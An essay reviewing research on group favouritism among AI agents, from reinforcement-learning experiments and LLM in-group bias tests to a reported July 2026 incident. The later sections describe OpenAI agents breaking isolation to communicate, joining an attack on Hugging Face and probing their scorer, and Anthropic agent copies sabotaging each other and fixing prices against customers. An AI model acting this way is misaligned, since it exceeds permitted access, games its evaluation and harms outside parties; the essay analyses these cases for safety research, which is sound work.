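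This is active harm, and it happened without group markers or any shared reward during the test. The two agents gained food by excluding the third, so it was not spite. More agents died when all of them were selfish, so sharing did not create the conflict. The agents seem to have learned from sharing to form alliances, which reduced total deaths but concentrated them on whoever was left out. Baker also found that agents in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food even more reliably.

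The weights in the gene-based rewards of Rosseau and colleagues (2025) run from 0 to 1, so the least similar agents are indifferent to each other rather than hostile, although the paper describes the range as "full adversity to full cooperativeness". Agents in these games also cannot harm others except by refusing to help.

Groups can overlap in their scheme, which is one of its attractions. Suppose agent A has the genotype [1, 1, 0, 0], B has [1, 1, 1, 1] and C has [0, 0, 0, 0]. B and C put no weight on each other's rewards, but A puts a weight of 1/2 on each of theirs. With b = 3 and c = 1, A should help both, while B and C should refuse to help each other. A also loses training reward if B or C harms the other, so it has a reason to prevent conflict between them.

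Baker, Radke and colleagues, and Rosseau and colleagues all leave open how agents that share rewards in a fixed group would treat outsiders they never met in training. A good test would let these agents help, ignore or attack outsiders, and would compare their behavior with that of agents trained only on their own rewards.

### The case against expecting hostility

Sharing might make agents kinder to everyone. If an agent meets only teammates in training, "help my teammates" and "help whoever is here" earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the agent to distinguish them. The broader habit may well be easier to learn, and an agent that learned it would give a newcomer the same help as a teammate. Radke and colleagues' agents could see who was an outsider and still learned to help outsiders if the benefit was five times the cost.

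Assortment doesn't imply hostility either. It makes the benefits of helping go mostly to other helpers, which gives nobody a reason to sacrifice anything to hurt others. Riolo and colleagues' agents only withhold help, and Alger and Weibull's theory predicts selfishness towards outsiders without any wish to harm them. In Choi and Bowles's model, assortment also helps maintain peace. Groups cooperate with each other when both have many tolerant members, so the benefits of tolerance go mostly to tolerant people.

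Selfish agents are arguably not a safe alternative. A selfish agent will raid its teammates, and it will also raid outsiders whenever it can keep enough of the proceeds.

I find the argument from assortment convincing within its limits, but the argument from habit can support either conclusion. The argument from habit applies best when outsiders are absent from training. If an agent trains alongside outsiders whose rewards have no weight in its own, it can learn that raiding them increases its reward. If the only outsiders it meets are opponents, as in Dota 2, the rules "attack this game's opponents" and "attack anyone who isn't on my team" earn the same reward. Hostility to outsiders therefore seems more likely to come from training teams against each other over something scarce than from sharing rewards within a team.

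### Ways to protect outsiders

The most direct remedy is to give each agent a small weight, v, on the rewards of everyone it affects. In the two-group example, any weight above 0.0625 stops the raid. A small weight doesn't stop favouritism, because an agent will help an outsider at b = 3 and c = 1 only if the weight is above 1/3. But favouritism is usually much less dangerous than raiding, and a team of agents may need some of it to do its job.

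The weight has to cover people as well as agents. If it covers only the other four agents, a raid that takes the same 8 units from human bystanders is still worth +0.5, and training could shift the harm onto them. People have no reward signal, so the designer has to estimate their losses, and any harm the estimate leaves out gets zero weight. The weights can also disappear if the algorithm scores agents against their own group's average.

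Evidence for this remedy comes mainly from the arithmetic. In Radke and colleagues' experiments with mixed rewards, the best mixture put some weight on everyone, which suggests that caring about other teams need not make agents less productive. But all the teams in Clean Up depend on the same river, and the experiments did not test whether agents would pass up a profitable raid.

Regrouping agents during training might also help, because an outsider could later become a teammate. Choi and Bowles found that larger groups and more migration between groups each led to fewer parochial altruists and fewer deaths in war. They explain that both factors make the groups more alike, so wars are rarer and have less effect on which traits spread. That mechanism depends on selection between groups, so it may not apply to gradient training.

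For trained agents, a lot depends on when the harm arrives. Suppose a developer redraws the two groups of four at random after every episode. Each of the other seven agents then has a 3/7 chance of being a teammate next time, which gives its future reward an average weight of 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21. If all the effects of a raid arrive in the next episode, the raid is worth

−1 + 3 × 0.21 − 8 × 0.21 ≈ −2.1,

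and training discourages it, provided the algorithm counts rewards from later episodes. If the effects arrive at once, the raid is still worth +0.5. Baker's results fit this calculation. The teams changed every episode, and the agents still learned to shut one of their number out within an episode. Regrouping probably does stop agents from learning lasting grudges against particular individuals, but that is a smaller benefit.

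A designer could instead hide the group markers so that agents have to treat everyone alike, but the agents may then treat everyone badly. In the two-group example, suppose an agent can help one of the other seven, chosen at random, without knowing which group it belongs to. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worth −1 + 3/7 × 0.5 × 3 ≈ −0.36, so the agent learns to refuse even its teammates. It would learn to help only if the benefit were more than about 4.7 times the cost. Alger and Weibull's business students have the same problem, because helping can evolve between classmates only if people can see who their classmates are.

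Hiding markers also doesn't prevent attacks that don't require choosing a victim, such as polluting a river that only outsiders use. And agents may not need markers to form groups. Baker's agents had no markers, but they could tell individuals apart and remember what each had done, which was enough for two of them to gang up on the third in Oasis.

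## Group bias that appears without shared reward

Agents can come to favour their own group even when they share no reward and leave no offspring. So although Baker's agents had trained with shared rewards before two of them ganged up on the third, the sharing may not have been the cause. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a group bias if agents have more experience with one group than another, and language models can pick one up from human writing. A biased agent is therefore weak evidence for any evolutionary account until someone has ruled out both causes.

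### Agents that start from nothing

In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained eight red and eight blue agents. Each had its own randomly initialised neural network, saw the game only as pixels and learned only from its own reward. The agents moved around a small world collecting three kinds of resource. When one agent fired a short-range beam at another and both had collected something, the pair earned more the more alike their collections were. An agent's colour did not affect the reward, so agents had nothing to gain by preferring red or blue partners.

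The groups differed only in their looks and in who met whom. Agents played about half their games with only their own colour and the rest in mixed games. The ratio of colours in the mixed games was fixed within a run and varied between runs, from 8:0 (no mixing) to 4:4. In the standard 6:2 setting, about 21% of an agent's companions over all its games had the other colour.

At intervals during training, Köster and colleagues let a frozen copy of an agent choose between a motionless red agent and a motionless blue one. They scored bias from 0 (no preference) to 0.5 (always the agent's own colour). Agents that never met the other colour showed the greatest bias and kept it. With any contact, the bias faded during training, and more contact meant less bias overall. The published statistics imply that, leaving aside the agent's own colour, the mix of colours during training accounts for about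 98% of the variation in bias between agents. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because agents in the same run learned from each other and were not independent cases.

Köster and colleagues attribute the bias to familiarity. Early in training, an agent has earned most of its rewards with partners of its own colour, so its network learns that approaching figures of that colour brings reward. It learns the same about the other colour later, because it has had less practice. Three variations support this explanation. The bias shrank when the groups were two similar shades of purple. It was very high when a wall let the groups see each other but not interact, so seeing outsiders was not enough to reduce the bias. It disappeared when the layout placed most agents next to a single partner of the other colour, provided the groups met.

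In another version, each agent had one distinctive pixel, and one agent in each group was a bad partner because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. When the delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group better than the one in the other group. Runs with a larger difference between the two also tended to have more group bias (correlations of 0.63 and 0.58, with 13 runs each). An agent that can't tell outsiders apart may avoid all of them because one is a bad partner.

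The assortment view does not seem to explain this bias, even though red agents mostly met red agents. In the 6:2 setting, 79% of a red agent's companions were red, compared with 21% of a blue agent's, so Bergstrom's r would be about 0.57. But r affects which traits spread only if something gets copied, and nothing was copied here. The matching also stayed the same throughout training while the bias faded. Agents gave up nothing by choosing their own colour, so the experiment produced favouritism without altruism or hostility.

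Agents can keep a learned bias even when it reduces their reward. In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, agents chose partners for a repeated social dilemma by visible features that correlated with being a good partner. Most never learned to choose by a partner's past behavior, although this would have earned them more reward. Groups can also form without visible differences. *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code* describes simulated agents that had no common identity and followed only two principles, reciprocity and transitivity (roughly, treating a friend's friends as friends). They formed groups that cooperated internally and defected against outsiders.

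### Habits learned from human text

Language models have a great deal of human behaviour to imitate, including a tendency to favour one's own group even when the groups are trivial. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the early 1970s with the minimal group paradigm, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues developed. Tajfel's team sorted people by something unimportant, such as which abstract paintings they preferred, and asked them to divide money between other people. Participants gave more to members of their own group. The effect appears even when people know that the sorting is arbitrary, and it seems to come more from warmth towards insiders than from dislike of outsiders.

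Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, comments on an audit that found similar "us versus them" thinking in many language models, and suggests they probably learned it from their training data. If so, giving a model a group name may prompt it to continue the text as a loyal member would, which requires neither reward sharing nor relatedness.

### Whether favouritism survives a cost

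Most tests of language models closely follow Tajfel's design. The prompt assigns the model to a group and asks it to divide points between a member of that group and an outsider, keeping none for itself. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that this design makes the group name look far more important than it is.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and everyone's choices went into the agents' logs. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions in which Chen changed one thing at a time, such as whether the agent saw the group names, had its log, or could keep points. The study covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Favouritism is the number of points given to the insider minus the number given to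 the outsider. For one of the smaller models, gpt-4.1-mini, the results were:

| Source of favouritism | Agent can't keep points | Agent can keep points |
|---|---|---|
| Group name alone | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Added by ten rounds of history | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Among the twelve models where the group name had a large effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once agents could keep points. History then mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models. It also affected how agents treated strangers who had a group name but had never played.

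An agent that gives away a point in this game loses exactly as much as the recipient gains, so b equals c and no reward weight or relatedness below 1 would favour giving anything. Yet agents with a history kept fewer than 3 of their 10 points on all but two of the OpenAI models, while agents without one kept between 3.4 and 8.7. The agents with a history seem to have learned from the log how much they are supposed to give, as well as to whom.

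Chen replaced the real log with four invented ones to find out what agents take from a history. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone shared equally. In the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had been generous. The table gives favouritism for four models when the candidates' group names were hidden and the agent could keep points.

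| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone shares equally | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Agents on all eighteen models favoured the other group if they had seen their own group do so. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's, the eleven stronger OpenAI models relied on the individual's record and the four smallest relied on the group's. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen and have no fixed loyalty to their group. The gpt-6-astra model fits this conclusion well. On its own, it split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, but it took sides after seeing a log in which others did. Claude Opus 5.5 is a partial exception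 because it copied generosity towards outsiders much more than favouritism towards insiders.

An agent with a built-in tendency towards parochial altruism should also favour its own group more when outsiders attack. Chen tested this with invented rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group. Favouritism rose in some models and fell in others, with no general effect.

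The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini, and only the nine stronger models showed a substantial effect under every wording. The points are worth nothing outside the conversation, and none of these agents had to give up its score on a task, as some OpenAI agents did in July 2026.

### Putting the group before the facts

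Group bias can also affect which answers an agent accepts. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas, which were short descriptions of an invented person's job and outlook. An agent answered an exam question alone, then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and answered again. The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

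When both peers were wrong, agents more often adopted the similar peer's mistake. On a set of difficult exam questions called MMLU-Pro, with personas as far apart as possible, the gap was about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Qwen3-8B. With the smallest difference in personas, it was 4 points or less. A correct peer helped much more if it was similar:

| GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, personas furthest apart | Correct final answers |
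|---|---|
| Both peers wrong | 53% |
| Only the different peer right | 58% |
| Only the similar peer right | 87% |

These gaps partly reflect the forced choice between two disagreeing peers. When they heard from only one peer, GPT-4o agents adopted a wrong answer 38% of the time if the peer was similar and 31% if the peer was different. Personas also carry information about competence, so an agent playing a software engineer might reasonably trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, although this should partly average out over many personas. Hiding the peers' personas or telling agents to ignore who had given each answer greatly reduced the bias.

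*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) avoids the problem of competence by including groups called just Blue and Green. It adapts a classic psychology experiment in which a person hears a whole group give an obviously wrong answer. Each of twelve open-weight models saw seven peers agree on a wrong answer, and conformity is the share of trials in which the model switched from its own answer to theirs. The last row of the table comes from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

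| Who was tested, and the groups | Peers with no group | Peers from own group | Peers from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, average of the three kinds of group below | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models, Blue and Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models, AI and human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Models, model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Models reasoning before they answer, average | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
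| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |

An in-group majority raised conformity by about a quarter in the models and by four fifths in people. The models reacted more strongly to outsiders, especially when the groups were meaningless. Letting models reason first made the average group effects too small to distinguish from chance.

In the classic experiments on people, a single ally who gave the right answer eliminated most of the conformity. In the models, a correct ally from the other group raised conformity to an in-group majority from 16.7% to 21.4%. Neither reward sharing nor kinship seems to explain this increase. The disagreement may have made the groups more noticeable.

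### Names that split a team

The agents in these tests mostly judge others without having to achieve anything together. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) gave teams a goal that all members would reach or miss together. Teams of 9 to 25 agents, running on models from up to five developers, had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few were left. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Only some teams could see which model family each agent came from.

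When agents saw family labels, they split into clusters that tended to adopt each other's votes. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how closely these clusters matched the families on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). The score ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 with labels and never exceeded 0.08 without them. On average, labelled teams took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text than unlabelled teams, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%.

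The researchers then shuffled the labels so that every agent had the wrong family name. The clusters mostly followed the false names, and clusters also formed around arbitrary colours, so the agents were not recognising their own kind by writing style. This counts against the idea that relatedness between copies of a model automatically produces cooperation, since the copies did not seek each other out when the labels were missing or wrong.

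It's less clear that the agents were loyal to their label. They may have used it to coordinate, since nine strangers who must agree on a leader have little else to base their choice on. In the voting-out game, the number of survivors needed for success equaled the size of the smallest family, so keeping one family was an obvious plan, and the clusters were clearest in that game. But if the agents did use labels to coordinate, it worked badly.

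### When the other group is human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked whether agents might side with each other against people. They gave 64 gpt-4o-mini agents a version of Tajfel's task. Each agent chose one of thirteen ways to award points to an insider and an outsider. Option 7 was roughly neutral, and lower-numbered options were better for the insider. In the harshest version, option 7 gave both recipients nothing, while option 5 gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. Option 5 resembles the raid in the two-group example, except that the agent gave up nothing by choosing it.

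In three versions of the task, agents' choices between an insider and an outsider averaged 4.7, 4.2 and 2.8 on the option scale. When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 6.9. The bias was weakest in the version where favoring the insider harmed the outsider most relative to the insider's gain, but agents still took points from outsiders in that version.

The bias disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human, with averages between 6.7 and 7.0. But it returned when the researchers led agents to doubt that the humans were real. Wang, Gu and colleagues infer that the models have learned a norm of fairness to people that limits the bias only while they believe people are involved. Soffer and colleagues' results fit this inference, because human peers were the only outsiders whose answers the models didn't significantly discount.

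The experiment is weaker evidence that agents see AI as their own side. The prompts told the agents that they were middle-school students, so their group consisted of schoolchildren and not explicitly of AIs. The agents also gave up nothing by making their choices. When Chen tested gpt-4o-mini, the effect of a group name was 2.7 points when the agent gave up nothing and 1.5 points when it had to give something up.

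### Why these results don't test the evolutionary prediction

None of these studies trained agents on each other's rewards, and only one of the main ones trained its agents at all:

| Study | Trained together? | Shared reward? | Where the group label appeared | Cost of favouring one's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | Yes | No, although both partners could gain from an interaction | Visible colour | None |
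| Chen | No | No | Prompt and log only | Points the agent could have kept |
| Lei and colleagues | No | No | Prompt only, as personas | Wrong answers |
| Soffer and colleagues | No | No | Prompt only | Wrong answers |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | No | No, only a common goal in the prompt | Prompt only | Slower decisions and more failures |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | No | No | Prompt only | None |

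(Developers may have trained some of the commercial models in teams beforehand, but these experiments don't examine that.)

The language-model studies therefore mostly test which human habits the models have inherited and what triggers them. They can't confirm or refute the claim that training on a group's reward makes agents favour that group. They also make that claim harder to test, because a language model that favours its team after team training may have done so before. If a group name alone produces about 2 points of favouritism, as in Chen's costly task, and a trained agent shows 3 points, training accounts for at most 1 of them.

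### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The obvious remedy is to train the same base model in different ways and compare the results. Suppose eight agents work in two teams of four. Each agent has its own task and a limited number of steps to finish it. It can use some of its steps to help another agent, which lowers its own score by 1 and raises the other's by 3. It can also carry out the raid from the two-group example.

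One version of the model trains only on each agent's own score. Another also gives teammates' scores a weight of 1/2 and outsiders' scores no weight. A third gives everyone's score a weight of 1/2, to show whether any effect comes from sharing or from limiting it to teammates.

Everything else has to be the same in all three versions. Agents should deal with teammates and outsiders equally often, since unequal contact was enough to bias Köster and colleagues' agents. The prompts should never name a group. Instead, agents could recognise their teammates by a shared folder, and everyone could get a new name in each game. A model might still associate the folder with human teams, but this would apply equally to all three versions.

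After training, the developer freezes the models and lets them meet strangers with no label and no history. Starting without a history matters because agents trained on team reward will have seen more helping, and Chen's agents copied whatever they saw. The agent must also need the steps it gives away to finish a task it is still trying to complete, because it is too easy to be generous with points that have no further use.

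The explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Model trained on own score | Model trained on team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from human text | Favours its group mainly when the prompt names groups | The same |
| Familiarity | No favouritism, because contact was equal | The same |
| Reward weights | Helps nobody | Helps teammates, refuses strangers, raids when its team gains enough |
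| Reward teaches a general habit of helping | Helps nobody | Helps teammates and strangers alike |

Varying the size of the benefit would make the test more precise. If another version were trained with a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2, the benefit at which it starts to help teammates should double. A threshold learned from human text should not depend on the weight, so a shift of about that size would be strong evidence that the reward had shaped the favouritism. The thresholds may not be exact, however, because Radke and colleagues' agents unexpectedly helped outsiders when the benefit was large.

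Another version could learn to imitate transcripts of the team-reward agents without receiving any reward. If it treated strangers the same way those agents did, the reward would matter only because of the behaviour it produced, and a developer could pass on the same bias by reusing old transcripts as training data. Each version would need several separate training runs, because even a thousand tests of one trained model would not show whether other runs give the same result.

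Even this experiment would test reward weights, not relatedness, because no agent leaves copies. To test relatedness, the developer would have to add selective copying. It would be best to start with the version trained only on its own score, because any helping that then spread could not come from a shared reward.

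## The OpenAI agents that gave up their own scores in July 2026

In most experiments on group bias, language-model agents give away points that have no further use. But in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents gave up what they believed was their chance of passing a test so that others might pass theirs. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

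*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how these agents treated each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents ran on a single research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task and expected its own score.

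### What the agents did for each other

Agents usually shared what they had learned even when this didn't help with their own task. Some that were running out of the computation OpenAI allowed them wrote up their notes so that others could carry on. An agent could easily have been a free rider, working only on its own task while urging the others to work on shared problems. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this, although agents did prefer work that would also help themselves, and a few stuck to their own tasks.

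Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances. The group wanted to know how the scorer, the program that would mark their answers, worked. One agent prepared a test that might have made its own run fail, and the results would reach the others only after that run ended. It reasoned, "So diagnostics not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Another agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. Its run ended right after the attempt, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

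Some of these agents volunteered only after being recruited. One coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers that had little budget left, and the recruiters were sometimes insistent. One agent that had promised to take part in an experiment later tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The agent then decided that fairness required it to keep its promise, but the investigators could not establish whether it took part.

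Joining the attack was a much less altruistic choice. Wijk and colleagues recorded every reason given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity. The study counted these as one category, so we can't tell how many of the 21 expected something in return. Most of the 100 therefore had a self-interested reason to join, even if the information would have been useful to everybody.

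These counts came from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied on the same model for most of that work. The model made errors that took them some time to catch. It also often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look kinder or better organised than they were.

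OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the transcripts cover only those that had found the others, so they can't show how helpful the average agent was. The report gives no overall count of sacrifices. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### What the sacrifices cost

Many of the agents that gave up their runs believed they had already failed, because they had seen the answer to their task in a way they expected the scorer to detect and penalize. One had a very large budget left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

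Hamilton's rule shows how little concern for others such a sacrifice needs. Suppose a pass is worth 1, an experiment is certain to end the agent's run, and the results will on average lead to two more passes among the others. The cost c is then the agent's chance of passing if it doesn't take part, and b is 2. It should take part if the weight w that it puts on the others' scores is above c/2:

| Agent's chance of passing otherwise | Weight on others needed to take part |
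|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.10 |
| 2% | 0.01 |
| 0% | Anything above zero |

In the last row, a completely selfish agent would be indifferent, so a polite request or a habit of being useful could be enough to make it choose the sacrifice. Sacrifices by agents that thought they had nothing to lose are therefore very weak evidence of altruism, even if they look dramatic.

The agents were apparently wrong about what they were giving up, though. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Some may have given up a pass without knowing it. The mistake matters more for predicting what training would do than for judging the agents' motives, because training responds to the reward an agent actually gets.

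Agents with more to lose are better evidence. The agent that first suggested experimenting on the scorer still had a score to lose when its turn came. It estimated that the risk of ruining its task was more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and that the riskier part of its plan had less than a 5% chance of being useful. It called off the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

A selfish agent would have made the same choice, and an altruistic one might have too, depending on how many others stood to gain. If a useful result had given ten of them a pass, the expected benefit would have been up to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 passes, against an expected loss of about 0.2. Any agent that weighted others' passes at more than 0.4 of its own, including one with full team reward, should then have gone ahead. But this agent also thought the group already had good enough evidence, so it may have expected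 the others to gain very little.

Other agents also considered what an agent could lose. When an agent with a live score asked about using a risky new technique, the agent that had developed it advised against using it without more testing, because the score was too valuable. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to give up. The agent that added its test to the "shared pool" seems to have still hoped to pass, so it may have accepted a real risk for others. The report doesn't show how large the agent thought that risk was.

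Relatedness explains little here, even though nearly all the agents were copies of one model, because nobody was copying the high scorers during the test.

### Four explanations

Some readers of the investigators' report proposed an explanation modelled on kin selection among animals. If OpenAI had trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores, training could have reinforced sacrifices that increased the sum. The agents might then have kept making such sacrifices in a test where scores were not shared.

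Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a hard problem, for an average total of 1. One of them gives up its own attempt to explore, and its findings raise the chances of the other four to 40%. The average total rises to 1.6, so team reward favours exploring. The explorer's own average score falls from 0.2 to 0, so training on that score alone discourages exploring. Partial sharing favours exploring if 0.8w > 0.2, or w > 1/4.

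This explanation works only if each agent had its own score to lose during training. A subagent that only reports to a lead agent has no such score, so it could learn to be useful without learning to give anything up.

Such a subagent might instead learn obedience. If it has always received its work from another agent, it may treat any request from an agent as an assignment. A third possibility is that agents helped because they expected help in return. The fourth is that they imitated people, whose writing is full of teams, promises and sacrifices. Each explanation predicts something different about when agents should give up their scores:

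| Explanation | More sacrifice when | Less sacrifice when |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward in training | The others stand to gain a lot | The agent has a good chance of passing |
| Obedience to requests | Another agent asks or insists | Nobody asks |
| Expected reciprocity | The others can repay the help | The agent's run is about to end |
| Imitation of people | The request appeals to loyalty or a promise | The request is a neutral technical one |

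Reciprocity explains the agents' behaviour least well. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered another the same help it wanted for itself, but these were a very small part of the agents' communication. The agents that left notes behind or volunteered near the end of their budgets could not expect anything in return. A general habit of returning favours, like the one Baker's agents learned, could still have contributed.

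Obedience fits the recruiting well. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the same coordinating agent. One volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." But obedience doesn't explain the agents that started experimenting after reading a general suggestion, or the one that withdrew from an experiment it had proposed.

Imitation is harder to rule out because a model that learned to write from people will describe almost any motive in human terms. An agent that mentions fairness may be motivated by it, or may be explaining a decision it would have made anyway. Chen's agents copied the generosity they saw in a log, and these agents also had many examples of generosity to copy.

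The shared-reward explanation fits the agents that weighed the group's gain against their own loss. It isn't needed for the clearest cases of sacrifice, in which the agents thought they had nothing to lose. Obedience and low stakes could together explain most of those cases. Agents that took risks without being asked, while they still hoped to pass, are harder to explain, and the report describes too few of them to tell whether shared reward or imitation is the better explanation.

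### What OpenAI has said about the training

In August 2025, Epoch AI noted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* that many multi-agent systems still relied on elaborate prompts, and expected this to change. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI confirmed that it trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which lets a model start a few subagents and divide a task among them.

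OpenAI reviewed its training records and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised ways to work together, which training had then reinforced. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from training with the tool, where working with other agents helps. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, became much more common.

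OpenAI's account gives a better explanation of why agents would look for each other than of why they would give up their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how it divided the reward. The subagents might have shared the lead agent's reward, had separate rewards or received no training. Other developers have published methods of all three kinds. OpenAI used shared rewards for its Dota 2 team and in Baker's experiments, but those were much earlier projects with different kinds of agents.

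An agent's own reward is enough to reinforce asking for help, because training makes asking more likely when an agent gets a missing answer from another and passes. That reward doesn't by itself reinforce giving help, since it doesn't include what a copy gains. Giving could still spread along with asking if agents learned to trade. OpenAI's made-up example of an unauthorised message supplies one answer and requests another, which looks more like a trade than a gift.

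Impossible tasks may also have kept training from removing the habit of helping. If an agent can't pass a task, helping doesn't change its own reward, so training on that reward doesn't discourage helping. OpenAI unintentionally included such tasks in training. They were common in the July test too, where 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. A tendency to help, whatever its source, could therefore have survived training in the same kind of situation where it later appeared.

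In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that public information covers only the training of subagents, and asks how readily agents will drop their own task for one that a group gives them. Anderson expects that rewarding agents for their individual contributions would invite free riding and false claims of credit. The lack of free riding in July is slight evidence that OpenAI hadn't trained its agents that way, but it doesn't show that the agents had shared a reward.

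Anderson also describes an apparently milder case of unauthorised cooperation, found by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way to OpenAI. If so, both incidents could have the same cause, but if not, a more general explanation, such as imitation of people, becomes more likely.

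### Copies that fought each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published two weeks before the reports on the OpenAI incident, shows copies of the same model behaving very differently from the OpenAI agents. In one experiment, three copies, at first unaware of each other, each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. In runs with every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

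Only one language could win, so an agent that gave way would lose its whole task and let at most one other agent finish. The others would gain no more than it lost, so an agent that gave their success any weight below 1 would have no reason to give way. The calculation changes in a stalemate, because an agent with almost no chance of finishing loses very little by stopping, much like the OpenAI agents that thought they had already failed.

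How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or not at all. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their programs, and the losers gave up their own instructions. This was a sacrifice, although in one run the eventual winner had looked for a test that seemed neutral but would favour its program.

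The copies didn't reliably work together on common goals either. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mostly by keeping to their own files. Only those running on Sonnet 5 both shared a lot of code and got most of it accepted. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Similar agents may therefore make the same choice without cooperating.

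The agents cooperated readily when each stood to gain. In a market game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices through the public listings when they didn't. This cooperation came at customers' expense and required no sacrifice from any seller.

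The situations were too different to show whether OpenAI's training made its agents more altruistic than Anthropic's. OpenAI's agents faced a common obstacle, and what one learned could help hundreds of others. Anthropic's programmers had incompatible goals, and its sellers profited from working together. A fair comparison would give both companies' models the same tasks, with scores that they could still lose, and would vary whether another agent asked for help. If OpenAI's agents gave up good chances of passing even when no one asked for help, and Anthropic's didn't, it would be worth checking whether the difference came from how each company had divided the reward.
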